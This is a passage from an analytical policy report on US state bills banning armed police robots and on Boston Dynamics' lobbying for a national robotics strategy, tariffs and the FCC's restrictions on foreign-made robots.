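Each chamber has approved a ban, but in different sessions. In July 2024 the Senate added one to a large economic development bill, as Senator Michael Moore's *Senate Approves $2.86 Billion to Boost Life Sciences, Climate Tech, A.I* (2024) reports. Negotiators from the two chambers then removed it from the final deal, according to Hoodline's *Beacon Hill Moves To Pull The Plug On Armed Robots* (2026), an AI-assisted local news report.

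On 20 May 2026 the House passed H.5444 by 155 votes to 1. John Gaskey, a Republican, cast the only vote against it and did not speak on the bill. The next day it went to the Senate Ways and Means Committee, where LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) still listed it at the end of August. No later Senate vote is known. On 30 November, Guariglia (2026) wrote for EFF in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that no laws protected Americans from armed police robots.

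The session ends on 5 January 2027, and the legislature discards unfinished bills (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). New rules allow formal sessions after July for bills in conference committees, the six-member panels that reconcile House and Senate versions (Healy, 2026, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*). H.5444 cannot benefit unless the Senate passes its own version. The Senate could still take up the bill in an informal session, where one member's objection can block it. The House vote was 155 to 1, so the Senate's priorities seem to be a bigger obstacle than any organized opposition.

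### New York and California

New York legislators proposed their own Responsible Robotics Act in March 2025 at a press conference where a Spot robot walked around. Violators would be fined $25,000 to $100,000, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*. The bill would also let officials use armed robots only to dispose of explosives or to destroy property when life was in danger. Boston Dynamics supported the bill. Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project called it an "important step" but wanted more done about police surveillance by robot.

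The same report describes a Montana bill that would forbid anyone, including police, from arming a robot, and a Rhode Island bill that would bar police from acquiring robot dogs or drones. The Rhode Island bill would reduce Boston Dynamics' sales. None of these bills had passed at the time.

California came closest to enacting such a law. Both chambers approved Assembly Bill 2681 unanimously, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 22 September 2024. According to the law firm Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics*, he considered the bill too restrictive because it would have limited potentially beneficial police uses of robots, including robotic force in some circumstances.

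Newsom had a point, because a ban like the one in Massachusetts rules out uses of robots that might save lives. Tear gas helped end the standoff at Hyannis, and a robot that could carry it inside might spare an officer from being shot. Such a ban is even harder to defend when a hostage-taker is about to kill, because a robot might be the only safe way to stop him.

But this is an argument for another exception, and legislators can write one, as Massachusetts has already done for bombs and locked doors. The Policing Project's *Accountability* framework recommends this kind of detailed regulation of how police may use robots. Most of the work that police now do with Spot, such as looking around a building or opening a door, needs no weapon. Legislators also have a reason to be stricter with robots than with officers, because police often justify deadly force by the danger to themselves, and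 an officer holding a tablet at a safe distance is in much less danger.

Without a law, police departments and their suppliers decide whether to arm robots, and suppliers can change their policies. In June 2026 EFF quoted Adam Bry, chief executive of the police drone maker Skydio, as saying that his company had been wrong to suggest it would stop the military from arming its drones. He called such bans by manufacturers "ultimately misguided". Bry was answering a question about soldiers, but Skydio also supplies many police forces, and after a veto, whether those forces can arm their drones still depends on company policy.

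## The campaign for a US national robotics strategy

Since 2023, Boston Dynamics has also asked the federal government for a national robotics strategy, a government-wide plan to support the making and adoption of robots. The company has more to gain commercially from the strategy it proposes than from a ban on armed robots, because the strategy would increase federal purchases of robots, lower the cost for other customers and restrict some Chinese competitors.

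### Lobbying and the 2026 strategy group

The campaign began when much of Washington was focused on the dangers of AI. Playter (2023), in *Written Statement of Robert Playter*, addressed a Senate forum whose title included "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". By June 2026, Boston Dynamics was testifying at a House hearing on "American Global Competitiveness at 250".

Congress.wiki, a site that compiles lobbying disclosures, lists the law firm DLA Piper as Boston Dynamics' lobbyist. The filings describe repeated work on support for the robotics industry, including language in the annual defense bill. DLA Piper (2025) also publishes a guide to the Congressional Robotics Caucus, a group of House members interested in robotics. The caucus's co-chairs, Republicans Jay Obernolte and Bob Latta, are among the sponsors of a bill that Boston Dynamics wants passed, though this does not establish that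 the lobbyists helped write it.

On 10 March 2026, Schulman attended a Commerce Department meeting with companies including Nvidia, OpenAI and Tesla, and said afterwards that he expected government support to produce a "policy direction in the near future". The Asia Business Daily's *Boston Dynamics Joins U.S. Private 'Think Tank' to Shape Robotics Strategy* reports that he also became a commissioner of the National Security Commission on Robotics for Advanced Manufacturing.

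Despite its name, this commission is a private body. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, launched it that month, with members from Nvidia, General Motors and several universities. Senators Ted Budd, a Republican, and Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, co-chair it with the think tank's chief executive. It plans to publish recommendations in March 2027. The government doesn't have to follow them, but the senators could promote them in Congress.

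In May, Schulman told Bloomberg TV that a US tariff on robots "could be of assistance" if the government took a "smart" approach, Bloomberg Government reported. He also said the company saw competition from around the world, not only from China.

### Fiorillo's case to Congress

Jason Fiorillo, Boston Dynamics' chief legal officer, made the fullest argument for a national strategy on 30 June 2026, before a subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The same day, Fortune (2026) published an article by Amanda McMaster, then the company's chief executive, that also called for one.

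*Testimony of Jason Fiorillo* (2026) begins with manufacturing. Fiorillo argued that falling birth rates will leave factories short of workers, and that humanoid robots can work in buildings designed for people, so owners would not have to rebuild. He said countries that deploy these robots will be better placed to make cars, semiconductors and defense goods at home. This is a good argument for using robots, but not specifically American ones, since a factory short of workers might be better off with cheap Chinese machines.

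Schulman described advanced mobile robots as the physical form of AI and warned that leading in software would not be enough if the software had to run on machines built by an adversary. He also called the robots dual-use, meaning they have civilian and military uses, and predicted that agile machines built for industry would eventually be useful on the battlefield.

Finally, he argued that foreign robots in critical jobs could give an attacker access. A compromised inspection robot might report a normal temperature on a failing part at a power plant, or stop working. He said it can be "practically impossible to rule out tampering" by a robot's own manufacturer.

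### The data loop

Fiorillo wants the government to move quickly because he believes robots improve through use. A factory robot records what it senses and the results of its movements. Engineers use these records to train its control software, the improved robot attracts more customers, and the larger fleet produces more records. Fiorillo calls this a "fly-wheel effect". Schulman made the same point to Bloomberg TV and said that China understood it.

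The mechanism is plausible, since developers increasingly train robots from examples, but Fiorillo gives no measurement of how much a larger fleet improves a robot. His evidence is that Chinese officials want 10,000 humanoids deployed by the end of 2026 and have told state-owned companies to open their sites for training. This shows that officials are committed to the theory, but not yet that larger fleets produce better robots.

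Spot's history is a reason to doubt Fiorillo's warning that whichever platform becomes dominant will gain a "substantial first mover advantage". He told the subcommittee that Spot, the first mover, dominated the research market from 2020 to 2022 and then lost it to cheaper Chinese robots. The best answer to this objection is probably that researchers write much of their own software, so Boston Dynamics learned little from the robots they used, and that newer training methods make better use of data.

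The loop also requires data to go from the customer back to the manufacturer. A chip plant or a police force may not allow that, and the same flow of data is part of why American officials fear Chinese robots.

### What Boston Dynamics wants from Congress

Fiorillo ended with five recommendations:

1. Pass the National Commission on Robotics Act as a step towards a national strategy.
2. Speed up adoption. Federal agencies would buy robots early, and Congress would explore tax credits and faster depreciation for American-made robots, including tax benefits for customers who pay for robots as a service. Agencies would also promote robots to industries that are slow to adopt them, as the Department of Transportation has begun to do with a prize competition.
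3. Set one national framework for AI and robotics, overriding state rules in areas such as safety standards, testing and commercial deployment.
4. Combine "targeted restrictions on high-risk technologies from abroad" with investment in American innovation, manufacturing and workers.
5. Support production of parts such as sensors, actuators and ball screws, either at home or in allied places such as South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and the European Union.

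Schulman did not ask for tariffs. He based his request for agencies to promote robots on the company's observation that manufacturers are "set in their ways". Some may be, but others may reasonably be waiting for evidence that humanoids work, as Boston Dynamics' own humanoid, Atlas, had not yet started its first industrial job.

The request to override state rules is in tension with the company's support for the Responsible Robotics Act. Fiorillo wanted the federal framework to include "clear prohibitions on misuse" and cited the company's support for responsible robotics laws, so he presumably did not mean to override state bans on armed robots. But a federal law on commercial deployment could block state restrictions that the company likes less. Congress would have to define carefully which state rules the law overrides, and Fiorillo did not propose wording.

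He described support for a national strategy as "overwhelmingly broad" and bipartisan, quoting five think tanks and two trade associations. Supporters do agree that the country should have a strategy, but they differ somewhat on what it should include. IEEE RAS's *Robotics Roadmaps from Around the World Spotlight of the Month* reports that American researchers and industry want a strategy that maintains basic research as well as domestic production. Fiorillo mentions innovation only in general terms and is much more specific about purchases and tax breaks.

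### The National Commission on Robotics Act

According to the Office of Congresswoman Jennifer McClellan (2026), the bill would direct the Commerce Department to set up a temporary, independent commission of 18 experts, appointed by the president and by congressional leaders of both parties. The commission would assess US competitiveness in robotics and recommend policies. Ripon Advance's *Young unveils bipartisan robotics bill to develop U.S. leadership strategy* (2026) adds that it would examine whether the country can keep a technological advantage in industry and retail. The bill would not itself create a strategy, so Congress or the president would have to act on the commission's advice.

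McClellan, a Democrat, introduced the House bill, H.R. 7334, with Obernolte and Latta on 3 February 2026. It went to four committees, any of which could slow it down (U.S. Congress, *National Commission on Robotics Act*). A bipartisan group of senators introduced a companion bill, S. 4686, on 4 June, which went to the Senate Commerce Committee. No later vote on either bill is known. Jeff Burnstein, president of the trade group A3, told The Robot Report that the commission could be "the first major step" towards a national strategy.

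A separate House bill, the GUARD Act, aims to keep Chinese humanoid and four-legged robots out of critical infrastructure. At a July hearing, Michael Robbins, head of the Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International, told lawmakers that China was using the "same PRC playbook" it had used for drones, according to IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026).

### Chinese subsidies and Spot's lost market

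China supports its robot makers. Fiorillo cited its national plans, tax deductions and state purchases. The company's own research found that Unitree and five other Chinese robot makers hold a "little giant" designation, which can bring grants and lower taxes. Fiorillo also cited an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that China spent more than $248 billion on industrial policy in 2019.

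But that estimate covers all Chinese industry, and a company's eligibility for grants does not show how much it received. Fiorillo went further, claiming that Chinese robots sell at prices "only" possible with government support. His testimony gives no robot's production costs, so it does not rule out the simpler explanation that Chinese companies make them more cheaply. *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (ABC News, 2026) quotes an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, who said Chinese manufacturers had been expanding production and cutting costs faster than most overseas competitors. Subsidies could have helped them do that, but so could nearby suppliers and a large home market.

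Independent figures support the claim that China leads in humanoids. The research firm Omdia counted about 15,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025. The Chinese companies Unitree and AGIBOT each shipped more than 5,000, while American makers such as Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred or fewer. McMaster's figure in Fortune, that China accounts for over 54 percent of robot deployments, is less relevant because it probably counts industrial robots, many of them the fixed arms that Fiorillo excluded from his subject.

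Boston Dynamics is the only source for the account of Spot's lost research market, and it gives no sales figures. The account is plausible because a university can buy several cheap robots for the price of one Spot. Fiorillo called the Chinese robots less reliable and less safe, but conceded that buyers found them "good enough". Buying them may be sensible for a laboratory with a small budget. He presents the shift as a sign of what will happen in other markets, and names five American police and public safety agencies that have recently adopted Chinese robot dogs. A power company might choose differently because a failed inspection has far more serious consequences than a failed student experiment.

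### Unitree's security flaws and Pentagon listing

The security evidence is stronger because much of it comes from outside the company. Fiorillo cited a September 2025 report in *IEEE Spectrum* on an exploit that could take over fleets of Unitree robots. He also cited a report that Unitree's humanoids sent data to China every five minutes. Security researchers also described a way to take over a robot through a network, and a Unitree cloud service that could make a robot run arbitrary commands.

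These reports point to poor security, which is dangerous whatever the cause, because criminals can exploit a flaw as easily as a government can. They do not establish that Unitree built the flaws in on purpose or that the Chinese state used them. Fiorillo acknowledged that flaws can expose customers even without "specific attack intent", but he described Unitree's "apparent ties" to the Chinese government and military. He then cited a Boston Dynamics paper on Spot's security as a contrast, though a company's account of its own product is weaker evidence than an outside test.

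On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon put Unitree on its list of Chinese military companies, along with Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. The listing is the Pentagon's judgment, not Boston Dynamics', that a company has ties to China's military or assists it. But it does not cover the security of Unitree's robots or stop private customers from buying them. Beijing said it "firmly opposes" the claim.

### The ban on new foreign robots

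On 28 July, four weeks after Fiorillo testified, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped approving new foreign-made robots. Most electronic devices need FCC authorization before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, and the agency added "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that cannot get it. The law firm Fenwick says the category includes humanoids, four-legged robots and other autonomous mobile robots.

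The rule is a partial ban. The FCC (2026) stated in its fact sheet that customers may keep their robots, shops may continue selling approved models, and the rule does not affect federal purchases. A foreign manufacturer can also ask the Pentagon for an exemption.

The rule is very broad geographically. The FCC (2026) identifies the robots in its legal notice "by place of production, not by entity", so a robot made in Switzerland needs the same exemption as one made in China. Boston Dynamics' South Korean ownership is not an obstacle, because the company builds its robots in the United States, but the origin of its parts could matter. A robot counts as foreign if it fails the "domestic end product" test in federal purchasing rules, according to Conventus Law, and that test generally considers where the components come from. Fiorillo's request for reliable suppliers in Asia and Europe suggests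 that American robot makers still depend on imported parts.

Schulman welcomed the decision. In the FCC's *What They Are Saying* (2026), a collection of supportive statements, he praised the agency for "bold leadership action" and said new listings left foreign-made robots "essentially banned from the US market". That overstates the immediate effect, because existing models remain on sale.

The Morningstar analyst said the restriction would protect American developers from price competition but would not "materially slow" Chinese humanoid development, because China has a large home market and other export markets. Omdia's Lian Jye Su warned that it could disrupt joint work between American and Chinese companies. Nvidia, for example, had just announced a design for humanoid research that uses a Unitree body. Beijing accused the United States of protectionism, according to a later AP version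 of the story.

Unitree warned investors in the prospectus for its Shanghai share sale that future models might not be able to enter the American market, but said its main existing products were still authorized. Ma (2026) reported this in *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* for the Chinese state-owned *Global Times*. Chinese analysts told the newspaper that the rule could slow American robotics research. They have an obvious bias, but Fiorillo supports their claim when he says university laboratories now rely heavily on cheap Chinese robots. Unitree's statement also reveals a weakness in the rule as a security measure, because shops can presumably still sell the robots in which researchers found flaws.

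On 28 October President Trump signed a proclamation finding that imports of robots, industrial machinery and their parts threaten national security. It imposed no tariffs, according to Stan (2026) in *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says*. Officials must first negotiate with trading partners and report back within 180 days, by late April 2027. If the talks fail, the president could choose tariffs or quotas. A tariff on finished robots would help Boston Dynamics against Unitree, but a tariff on parts would raise its costs, which may be why Schulman attached a condition to his support.

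### Schulman's change of position

At DJI, Schulman opposed bans based on country of origin, and he complained about geopolitics when he left. He has now praised a rule that excludes robots because of where they were made.

Schulman's best defense is that by 2023 he had already accepted the military's concern about depending on Chinese drones, and Fiorillo makes a similar argument about robots in factories and power plants. American drone users also already depended on DJI when officials began restricting it, whereas few businesses yet depend on Chinese humanoids. The FCC's rule also does not apply to existing models and allows exemptions.

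This defense works for dependence but not for spying. Because buyers cannot rule out tampering, as Fiorillo says, Chinese robot makers are in the position that frustrated Schulman at DJI, where no audit could prove a negative. Boston Dynamics also has the same incentive to stoke fear that he criticized in DJI's American rivals. The security flaws in Unitree's robots give Boston Dynamics' warnings a firmer basis than vague suspicion. But the common security standards Schulman favored at DJI would address those flaws directly, and they would also apply to Spot.

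### Military customers

Fiorillo used the military value of Boston Dynamics' robots as a reason for federal support, although the company refuses to arm them. He told Congress that American and allied forces use the robots to investigate and neutralize improvised bombs, guard sensitive areas and enter dangerous spaces. He also cited a contract to supply Spot to the Dutch Ministry of Defence.

Selling an unarmed robot to an army is consistent with the 2022 pledge and the Massachusetts bill. Neither prohibits a soldier from sending Spot to inspect a bomb, which is much the same way a police bomb squad uses it.

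Fiorillo's examples pose a harder problem. To show why the industry matters to national security, he pointed to Chinese robot dogs armed with machine guns and to the drones that Ukraine says now destroy more than 80 percent of enemy targets. Boston Dynamics could not supply an American equivalent without breaking its own rules. The best reply is that a healthy commercial industry would give the country engineers, factories and parts suppliers that other companies could draw on to build weapons.

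That reply is coherent, but it makes the company's refusal narrower than it first sounds. Boston Dynamics would keep guns off its own robots, yet part of its case for public money is that the robotics industry could help others build armed ones. Fiorillo did not propose any condition on federal support that would prevent this.
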